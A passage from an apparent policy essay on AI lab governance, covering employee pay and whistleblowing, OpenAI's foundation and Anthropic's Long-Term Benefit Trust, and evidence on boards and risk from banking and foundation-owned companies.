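The extra chance would have to be above 9.5 per cent. She could therefore still favour quite a dangerous release despite a bonus that sounds generous, and any ordinary shares she owns would raise the threshold further.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as a serious accident. According to the chapter, a board under pressure might manipulate the measure, so an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust could decide instead. Some dangers might take longer than three years to appear, but few engineers would accept pay they couldn't collect for a decade.

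A lab could avoid the problem by borrowing money to pay its staff in cash. The chapter describes a type of bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, and another that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission. Profit-minded shareholders would then lose money if they pushed the company to abandon its social goals. But lenders would have to accept a poor return in exchange for a safer lab, and there may not be enough of them to fund a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year.

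### What employee shares do in other industries

Evidence from companies outside AI suggests that the form of employees' pay matters. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each, and a gamble is equally likely to raise the price to $150 or lower it to $50. A worker whose savings are all in 1,000 shares gains nothing on average and might lose half her savings, so she has good reason to oppose the gamble. Another worker has 1,000 options to buy shares at $100. They will be worth $50,000 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $25,000. If he would otherwise have to use them now, when they are worth nothing, he should welcome the gamble.

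Francesco Bova and co-authors (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, found that US companies whose ordinary employees owned more of the stock tended to take less risk. They attribute this to workers having both their wages and their savings tied to one company, which makes their risk hard to diversify. This finding runs against the superstakeholder argument, but it concerns financial risk. Workers who want a steady share price may still prefer a release that endangers only people outside the company. AI engineers also worry less about losing their jobs, so they have less reason to be cautious.

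In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) compared several hundred US companies accused of misreporting their accounts with similar companies that weren't accused. During the misreporting, the accused companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than the comparison companies did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

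An employee who exposes a fraud lowers the value of her options, so managers may have granted options to keep employees quiet. The study can't rule out other explanations. Managers who inflate the share price may find options an unusually cheap way to pay people, and employees at some companies may have had less chance to notice the fraud. Even so, the finding is relevant to AI labs because outsiders see little of what happens inside them. A lab may lose one of its few sources of warnings if everyone who could warn of a problem would lose money by doing so.

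A large share sale could make employees more independent. An engineer with a few million dollars in the bank can resign or annoy her employer without worrying about how she will support herself. Nobody has tested this effect at AI labs.

### Workers on the board

Employees can also have a formal vote. In Germany, workers elect some members of many companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used a change in the law to measure the effect of having worker representatives on the board. Stock corporations formed before August 10, 1994 had to give them a third of the seats, while small ones formed after that date were exempt. Companies founded shortly before and after the change should otherwise be similar.

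Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or on workers' share of the company's income. If anything, their companies invested more in buildings and equipment. The directors evidently didn't strip the company of assets for their colleagues' short-term benefit, but they had only a third of the votes and couldn't force through much on their own.

The study didn't measure accidents or harm to outsiders. *Voice at Work*, by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, came a little closer. It examined a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers a voice on boards or advisory councils at companies with at least 150 employees. Workers' health and other measures of job quality improved slightly at most.

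Worker directors have more reason to care about colleagues than about strangers. Workers held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests. They may not have known, but their presence on the board didn't prevent it. At an AI lab, an employee elected to the board would understand the models better than most outside directors do, and colleagues could tell her things that managers had left out of their reports. Whether she used that knowledge to slow a release would depend on what the employees who elected her wanted.

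### When staff asked for restraint

Google's employees won the best-known victory for caution in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, so giving it up cost Google little. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles.

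OpenAI's employees got better exit terms in May 2024. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Within days, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and told them they could keep their shares. Bad publicity and doubts about whether the terms were legal had made them hard to defend. The change reduced the financial risk of warning the public after leaving, but it didn't slow any model.

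The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked labs to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it financially;
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
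- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

No leading lab adopted the full list. The letter may have helped persuade legislators to protect whistleblowers, but it didn't change any known decision about a model.

Employees wrote letters about military work again in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own companies to hold the same limits. Within days, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. After criticism from staff and the public, it amended the agreement to spell out restrictions on domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. The employees may have helped improve the agreement's wording, but both OpenAI and Google still supplied the military.

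These campaigns involved a much smaller share of the workforce than the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, and they usually made weaker threats. OpenAI's staff had a single demand, a deadline and a job offer from Microsoft. A few hundred people at a company as large as Google can embarrass its managers but can't stop its work. It is also easier to agree that a named person should return than to agree on how dangerous a model is. There is no public case of employees forcing a frontier lab to hold back a finished model. Quiet objections may well have delayed some releases without outsiders hearing of them.

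### Who is left after a resignation

Some employees leave instead. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI within hours of each other. Together they had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, the opposite of what Leike wanted. But less than two weeks later, the board created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. The uproar over the resignations may have contributed, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and dealing with the scandal over its exit contracts.

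Resignations continued in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February, warning that the world was in peril. No public change of policy followed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, so his departure removed someone who was making models more capable. Days later, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Nothing public shows that the resignation prompted his call, and he had written about the dangers of AI for years.

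Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing its own alignment methods, stayed at the company. He put the risk that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. By staying, he keeps access to the models and a chance to influence decisions. The company also benefits from his reputation, which could reassure people more than the company's plans justify.

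The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that those who care most about its decline are often the first to leave. The organisation then loses its most determined critics just when it needs them. But a threat to leave can make managers take complaints more seriously.

The mix of staff can change quite quickly even if most worried employees stay. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about safety. Each year, 20 per cent of them leave, compared with 10 per cent of the others. After three years, with no hiring, the lab has

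300 × 0.8³ ≈ 154 worried employees and 700 × 0.9³ ≈ 510 others

The worried group has shrunk from 30 per cent of the staff to 23 per cent. Hiring could reverse the decline or speed it up. A lab known for losing its safety researchers will probably find it harder to hire more of them.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left. Campbell testified that the company became more focused on products and eventually eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. Fried and Reiter observe that Murati and Sutskever, whom they count among OpenAI's more safety-minded leaders, each left to start a competing company. They suggest that firing Altman may have made OpenAI less safe in the end.

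The effect on the whole industry is harder to judge. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded. Worried researchers may have more influence if they gather at one lab than if they are scattered across several. But a new lab also adds a competitor, and in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, more teams meant a greater chance of disaster. Careful researchers also do little to restrain the least careful company by joining the most careful one.

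### What whistleblower law adds

An employee who wants to object without quitting needs protection. Toyota lets any worker stop the production line by pulling a cord, and nobody may punish them for doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI labs. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome would challenge each important decision before the lab acted on it. An outside supervisor would see a record of the challenge, but the public would not learn the challenger's name.

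California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives employees weaker protection. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors and officers every quarter.

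SB 53 closes part of a gap that the *Right to Warn* letter identified. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but a lab can take a serious risk without breaking any law. SB 53 also gives directors something OpenAI's old board thought it lacked, a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's candour. Under such a system, an engineer who knew that a model had skipped its safety review could have told the directors without giving her name.

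The protection covers only staff whose job involves safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on older laws. It doesn't cover someone who goes to a newspaper. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, which may be hard to establish when experts disagree about what a model can do. Even when the law protects an employee who reports a danger, it doesn't require the lab to stop.

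It also does not compensate an employee for money she might lose if her warning lowered the share price. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

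A similar reward would be harder to design for AI safety because a disaster that a lab avoids, unlike fraud, leaves no money to recover and share. A state could pay a fixed amount for a warning that led to a penalty, but the amount would have to be large to matter to an engineer with millions of dollars in shares. Protection from punishment will therefore do most for employees who already want to speak but fear for their careers. It is less likely to persuade those who would rather wait until they can sell their shares.

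## Can directors chosen by a trust or foundation put safety ahead of profit?

An employee's warning achieves little unless someone with authority acts on it. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation chooses every director of the business, and at Anthropic a trust chooses most of the board, so investors can't simply vote out directors who give up profit for safety. The foundation and the trust have enough legal power to put safety first. But there is no public case of either stopping a model, and OpenAI's nonprofit lost the only major dispute that became public.

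### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

By 2019, OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. It set up a company that could take investors' money but gave investors no say in who ran it:

1. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company and chose their own successors.
2. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 times for the earliest. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.
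3. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.
4. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but agreed to reinstate him within five days under pressure from staff and investors. OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. The attorneys general were able to set conditions because they supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court.

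In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The restructuring removed the caps on profit and gave the foundation about 26 per cent of the shares. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, the foundation alone appoints and removes the PBC's directors. Fried and Reiter report that it can also veto major transactions. Delaware's conditions, listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), preserve the foundation's access to the company's models and employees and require advance notice to the attorney general of significant governance changes.

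The conditions also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide a matter of safety or security. Directors of an ordinary PBC balance profit against other interests, so they could decide, for example, that earning $5 billion justified a release that might help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's directors would have to make that decision without considering the money.

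The rule's strength depends on the board's willingness to apply it. Nearly every release is both a safety decision and a commercial one, so directors who want the $5 billion could treat a release as a product launch that has already passed its safety tests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can prevent this because it can halt a release even after the model has met the company's own thresholds. It can also order changes to safety procedures, which costs much less than halting a release.

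The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, but they could also agree to relax them. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Who sits on both boards

The foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. Fried and Reiter found that, after the restructuring, the foundation had appointed all but one of its directors to the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. The committee then had four members, so the other three also sat on the board of the business they might have to stop.

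Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the PBC's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the PBC's board meetings but can't vote, according to Stokel-Walker. Kolter also attends them and must receive all the safety and security information that the PBC's directors get, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). This gives both men a chance to hear about a problem early without being responsible for the company's sales.

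Sharing directors has an advantage, because people who know the business can tell which safety claims need closer scrutiny. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The foundation also has a financial interest. With 26 per cent of the shares, it would lose about $520 million if a delay reduced the value of the business by $2 billion. A director might sincerely regard that as money taken from medical research or poor countries. The safety rule requires the PBC's directors to ignore shareholders, including the foundation, but a director who also helps decide how the foundation spends its money may find that hard.

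### Anthropic's trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust's single share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, though Zinner says it needs further approval for one of those four choices. The co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so they decide the other three.

The trust has seats for five trustees and had filled four by the time of the flotation. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. They elect one another to one-year terms and can be re-elected any number of times.

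Anthropic still has several ties to its trustees. Its board chose the first ones. The current trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new one, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. In August 2026 a trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). A trustee who would like to work at Anthropic has a reason not to quarrel with its managers, though none of this shows that any trustee has been lenient with the company.

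Trustees can't stop a release themselves. The flotation documents deny them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to proceed roughly like this:

1. Learn about the danger, from managers, directors or staff.
2. Advise the company's leaders to wait.
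3. If the leaders refuse, ask the trust's four directors to order a delay.
4. If those directors refuse too, replace them, which takes a majority of the trustees.
5. Rely on the new directors to overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

A lab could release the model long before the trustees reached the last step, so the trustees' main power is to influence how directors act beforehand. A director who knows that the trustees can replace her may ask harder questions months before a launch, and outsiders would never know that she had asked them.

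The power also depends on the trustees using it promptly. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, the software executive Jay Kreps, left in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found that the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he could have won a vote that all the trust's directors opposed.

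### Who could overrule the trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. The majority required would rise as the trust gained seats on the board. Fried and Reiter call the power a "kill switch", because investors could use it to end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen.

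Their account dates from May 2026, before Anthropic adopted a new charter for its flotation, so it may not fit the listed company. The trust's terms were already obscure, and loops could find no kill switch, or power to override the trust, in the charter that Anthropic filed in September. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent, so any such power had to come from the trust agreement, which was not public. Less than a month before the flotation, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

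Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them. Employees' Class E shares carry votes on a few protected matters. This doesn't show whether investors kept a separate power of removal, or what majority they would now need.

Even if investors did keep it, they would have trouble using it against the founders' wishes. Suppose that removing the trust takes 75 per cent of the votes. If the founders' special share counts, other shareholders have at most 39 per cent and can't succeed. If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 22 per cent. The others would then need

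75 ÷ 78 = 96 per cent

of their own votes. If the founders gave away 80 per cent of their shares as they have pledged, they would keep about 4 per cent of Class A, and support from 78 per cent of the others would be enough. The 75 per cent is an invented figure, but any high threshold would have a similar effect. In practice, the trust has less to fear from Wall Street than from Anthropic's own founders and staff.

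An alliance of founders and employees could defeat Anthropic's trustees, as a similar alliance defeated OpenAI's old board. If the trustees tried to remove Amodei over a dangerous model, the founders might oppose them, and so might employees with valuable shares. Anthropic's staff may be able to vote rather than threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff had to. But employees who joined because they feared AI could side with the trustees, leaving the founders without enough support.

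The trust would gain influence if enough founders left that their special share lapsed. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors in one election. Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the trust loses its Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, no matter who obtained the share.

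The two labs' arrangements differ in several ways:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the company's directors? | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four and the general vote three |
| Who chooses the guardians? | The foundation's directors | The trustees |
| What do the guardians' organisations own? | About a quarter of the business | One share with no claim on profits |
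| Can the guardians halt a release directly? | Yes, through the safety committee | No |
| Who could override them? | Not investors, though the attorneys general could agree to new terms | Founders with employees, by Mowshowitz's reading, and perhaps a supermajority of shareholders |

### The case for the trust

Anthropic defends the trust by arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can demand better terms from a company or go elsewhere, but outsiders whom an AI model might harm have no contract to renegotiate. Ordinary directors won't represent these outsiders either, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The PBC form allows directors to consider outsiders but gives them no incentive to do so, as Bebchuk and colleagues' study of 110 company sales also suggests.

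The trust's designers created what Anthropic calls "a different kind of stockholder". A director who wants to keep her seat has to satisfy people who gain nothing from a higher share price. Lawyers who worked on the design explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that they meant the trust to supplement the public benefit corporation form. They phased in its board seats so that the company could correct mistakes before the trust controlled the board.

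Anthropic wanted trustees to deal with extreme events and didn't expect them to get involved in everyday business. For example, it wanted them to make sure that leaders had good reasons to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic also declined to recommend the design to other companies until it had seen the results.

This is a good answer to the problem of directors who depend on investors, but it raises a similar problem with the trustees. Trustees neither lose money nor gain anything by protecting the public, and nobody outside the trust can reappoint the careful ones or dismiss the lazy ones. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

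### Too timid or too reckless?

Most critics expect trustees and the directors they choose to do too little. A lab needs investors' money, suppliers' computers and the goodwill of founders and staff who own shares. A part-time trustee with no money at stake has little reason to oppose all of these groups over a danger that may never materialise. On this view, trustees and their directors will keep approving releases, and people will eventually stop noticing them.

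Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen but worry more than others about guardians who do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals" because they act for humanity, which can't dismiss them. A mission such as benefiting humanity is also too vague for anyone to reward guardians for how well they serve it. Guardians might therefore harm investors badly and, through poor judgment, also defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "Ben & Jerry's risk".

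Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont ice cream maker known for its left-wing politics. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to create a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. The directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and its "social mission", while Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

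In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor got involved, and the directors and Unilever sued each other. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

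Ben & Jerry's directors had argued that selling ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls was inconsistent with their mission. In 2022 Unilever overruled them and gave the licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's there. Three years later it moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, so the directors could no longer harm Unilever.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, which nearly wiped out investors and, in their view, may have left the company less safe. They think the kill switch makes a similar disaster less likely at Anthropic, because trustees will be careful not to provoke investors into removing them. They concede that the kill switch also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

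That is a serious drawback, because investors would be most tempted to remove the trust when it was about to block something very profitable, which is when people outside the company would need it. If the kill switch still existed after the company went public, the founders' votes might protect the trust from investors, but only as long as the founders agreed with the trust.

### Two failures, read another way

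Fried and Reiter count only three companies whose guardians could override investors and whose missions conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both companies had a public crisis. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI has had one in the more than seven years since it admitted investors. Together that makes two crises in about 29 years, or one every fourteen or fifteen years. With so few cases, neither this rate nor the fact that both companies had a crisis is much use for predicting the next one.

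The failures also have other possible explanations. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians could make an announcement but couldn't control what happened next, and Unilever could defeat them because it held the operational and financial rights. Directors who also controlled the licence might have succeeded. The guardians' failure could therefore be evidence that guardians need more power, or at least that they shouldn't start disputes they have no means of winning.

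It's also hard to know how much of Unilever's loss was the directors' fault. Its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after investors learned of its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which was unrelated to ice cream. The directors wanted the sales to stop, so they failed by their own standard. If they had wanted only to avoid taking part, they could have claimed a partial success, because Unilever's deal left someone else owning the Israeli business and selling under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Fried discloses in the paper that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes it discusses.

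OpenAI fits the theory less well. No dangerous model was at issue when the directors fired Altman, so the firing is a doubtful example of guardians taking safety too far. Investors also didn't lose money, since the company's valuation had risen more than eightfold by February 2026. And the directors gave in to staff and Microsoft, which looks at least as much like doing too little for safety as doing too much.

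It is uncertain whether the crisis made OpenAI less safe, partly because nobody can say what the old board would have done with later models. OpenAI lost researchers who were worried about safety, and some of them started competitors. But the crisis also drew the attention of regulators, who later helped preserve the nonprofit's control and gave its safety committee explicit power to halt releases.

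Fried and Reiter's warning is most convincing as advice about which powers guardians should have. Firing a chief executive threatens the whole company, so employees and investors have strong reasons to resist. Holding back one model for two months does them far less harm, so they are more likely to accept it. OpenAI's safety committee now has this more limited power to delay a model. Anthropic's trustees can advise managers and ask directors to act, but the only thing they can do by themselves is change the board.

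Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would benefit society much, because rivals without guardians would take any profitable opportunity those labs gave up. This is true of some risks, but where each lab's model could cause a disaster on its own, a careful board still removes one source of danger.

### Chocolate, insulin and car parts

There is far more evidence if we include companies with charitable owners whose missions clash less sharply with profit. Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, both have outside investors and a charitable owner with most of the votes. Fried and Reiter exclude them because these owners largely want what investors want. The Hershey Trust pays for a boarding school for children from poor families, so higher profits mean more money for the school. Novo Nordisk's foundation spends its dividends mostly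 on science and medicine.

Trusts and foundations that control companies don't always favour caution. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave after the company's foundation, which has a charitable mission and a majority of the votes, demanded a bigger change to the board. The foundation wanted the company to compete harder because it thought the directors had reacted too slowly as a rival, Eli Lilly, gained ground in the US market for weight-loss drugs. It installed its own chair, a former chief executive of the company, as chair of the new board.

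Hershey shows what can happen when a public official supervises a trust's trustees. In 2002 the trust tried to sell its controlling stake so that its school would not depend on one company, and Hershey's share price jumped. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, feared for jobs in the town of Hershey and won a court order against the sale, and the trustees gave up. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and they thought the sale would have left the schoolchildren better off. OpenAI's safety conditions also depend on two elected attorneys general, whose successors may care more about local jobs than about the risks of AI.

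Foundations own many large businesses in northern Europe. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundations kept their shares longer than other owners did, and that the companies they owned replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark were about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. This surprised economists who expected managers to grow lazy without pressure from shareholders.

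The low debt of foundation-owned companies is encouraging, because heavily indebted owners had worse safety records in the nursing home studies. But founders may have been more likely to give foundations companies that were already stable, and would rarely have given them failing ones. The studies of foundation-owned companies also measured finances and survival, not injuries or harm to strangers.

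Bosch's record is a reason not to assume that foundation-owned companies take care to avoid harming outsiders. A charitable foundation owns most of the German manufacturer, so Bosch had no shareholders pressing for dividends. It still supplied engine-control units and software for the Volkswagen diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests. In 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for failing to supervise this work properly.

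In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Their most useful finding for AI labs may be that companies did better financially when their own board was more separate from the foundation's. They suggest that a separate foundation board can judge the business from outside, much as a good owner would, whereas directors who sit on both boards assess their own decisions.

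This is a correlation, and it concerns profit. But if the explanation is right, it should apply even more strongly to safety, where the supervisors may have to tell managers to stop. OpenAI's foundation started with almost the same directors as the company it controls. Anthropic's trustees are a separate group from its board, so they are better placed to judge the company's decisions, though they have less power to block them.

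### Have the guardians ever stopped a release?

Anthropic's trust has used its power to elect directors, and OpenAI's board once used its power to dismiss the chief executive. No public record shows the trust or either lab's board delaying or blocking a particular model. Kolter has declined to say whether his committee has ever done so. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay himself, and nothing public shows that the trustees asked for it.

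This silence has several possible explanations. Managers may have held back every doubtful model before the guardians had to object. The guardians may have won several arguments in private, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's could have done during their two quiet decades. Or they may have approved everything they were shown. A lab that wants credit for its guardians has a reason to reveal a veto, but it has a stronger reason not to admit that its managers wanted to release something dangerous.

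The trustees have more chances to intervene than the public record shows. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This would give the trustees time to press the directors before the company acts. The notices and any objections are private.

Guardians could reveal more without publishing technical secrets. OpenAI's safety committee could state each year how many releases it reviewed and how many it delayed or changed. Anthropic's trustees could do something similar in the company's public benefit report, which it intends to publish annually. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from them. If they used a future commentary to describe a decision they had opposed and what happened next, outsiders would have their first direct evidence of what the trust can do.

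## Which directors make a board more cautious?

A trust or foundation can choose directors who don't depend on investors, but those directors won't hold back a dangerous model if they wrongly think it is safe or learn of the danger too late. Caution may therefore depend on whether directors are independent of managers, whether they understand the risk, and whether they get information in time and have the authority to act on it. Studies of other industries, mostly banking, suggest that independence does little by itself and that having expert directors is sometimes associated with more risk-taking. The evidence on senior risk officers is more encouraging, especially for those who report directly to the board.

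### Independent of managers, loyal to shareholders

Stock exchanges count a director as independent if she doesn't work for the company and has no close business or family ties to its managers. She can oppose the chief executive without risking her career. But shareholders usually elect her, and they may want more risk than the chief executive does.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, found that large banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally did worse in the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. Their index of how shareholder-friendly a board is covers directors' independence, along with the board's size, committees and transparency. Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* reports that, among the study's 164 banks from around the world, shares in the worst-performing quarter gained 39 per cent in 2006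 and then lost 85 per cent in the crisis. Shares in the best-performing quarter gained 26 per cent and then lost 15 per cent. Beltratti and Stulz think the worst performers had taken risks that investors rewarded until the losses came.

Studies of board independence alone have mixed results. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) found that US banks with more independent boards had steadier share prices. But *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks with independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some tests did worse. Unlike these bank directors, mission guardians aren't chosen by investors, so the bank studies can't show whether that kind of independence works.

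### Experts who took more risk

Many people blamed the financial crisis on directors who didn't understand what their banks were doing. Minton and colleagues counted independent directors as financial experts if they worked in finance, held a finance job at another kind of company, taught the subject or invested professionally. About a quarter of independent directors at the US institutions they studied met that definition between 2003 and 2008. At JP Morgan Chase, only two of the twelve did.

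Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the financial crisis and lost more during it. Bank shares fell by an average of 40 per cent in 2007 and 2008, and a one-standard-deviation increase in expertise was associated with a further drop of 5 per cent. Across all the institutions, this link disappeared once Minton and colleagues controlled for property lending and other exposures. It remained among the larger institutions, where banks with more expert directors also had thinner capital cushions. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), rules out the explanation that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted.

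An expert may see more clearly how shareholders gain from risk. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $90 of insured deposits and $10 of equity, and is considering a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $20. If it wins, the equity is worth $30. If it loses, the equity is worth nothing and the government's deposit insurer pays depositors the missing $10. The gamble earns nothing on average, but it raises the average value of the equity from $10 to $15, so a director who understands this and is loyal to shareholders should support it. Minton and colleagues also suggest that experts are more comfortable with complicated products because they know them well.

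Both explanations could apply to AI. If a lab causes more damage than its assets can cover, its shareholders don't have to pay the rest. And a director who has spent her career building models may be relaxed about a model's ability that alarms other people.

Fernandes and Fich (2009), by contrast, studied 398 US banks and found that those whose outside directors had more financial experience earned better returns in the crisis and were less likely to fail. They counted years of banking experience, whereas only 12 per cent of Minton and colleagues' experts were commercial bankers. Directors who have seen loans go bad may be more careful than those who know finance in general. But *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that, among 200 German cooperative banks, those with more financial expertise on their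 supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better.

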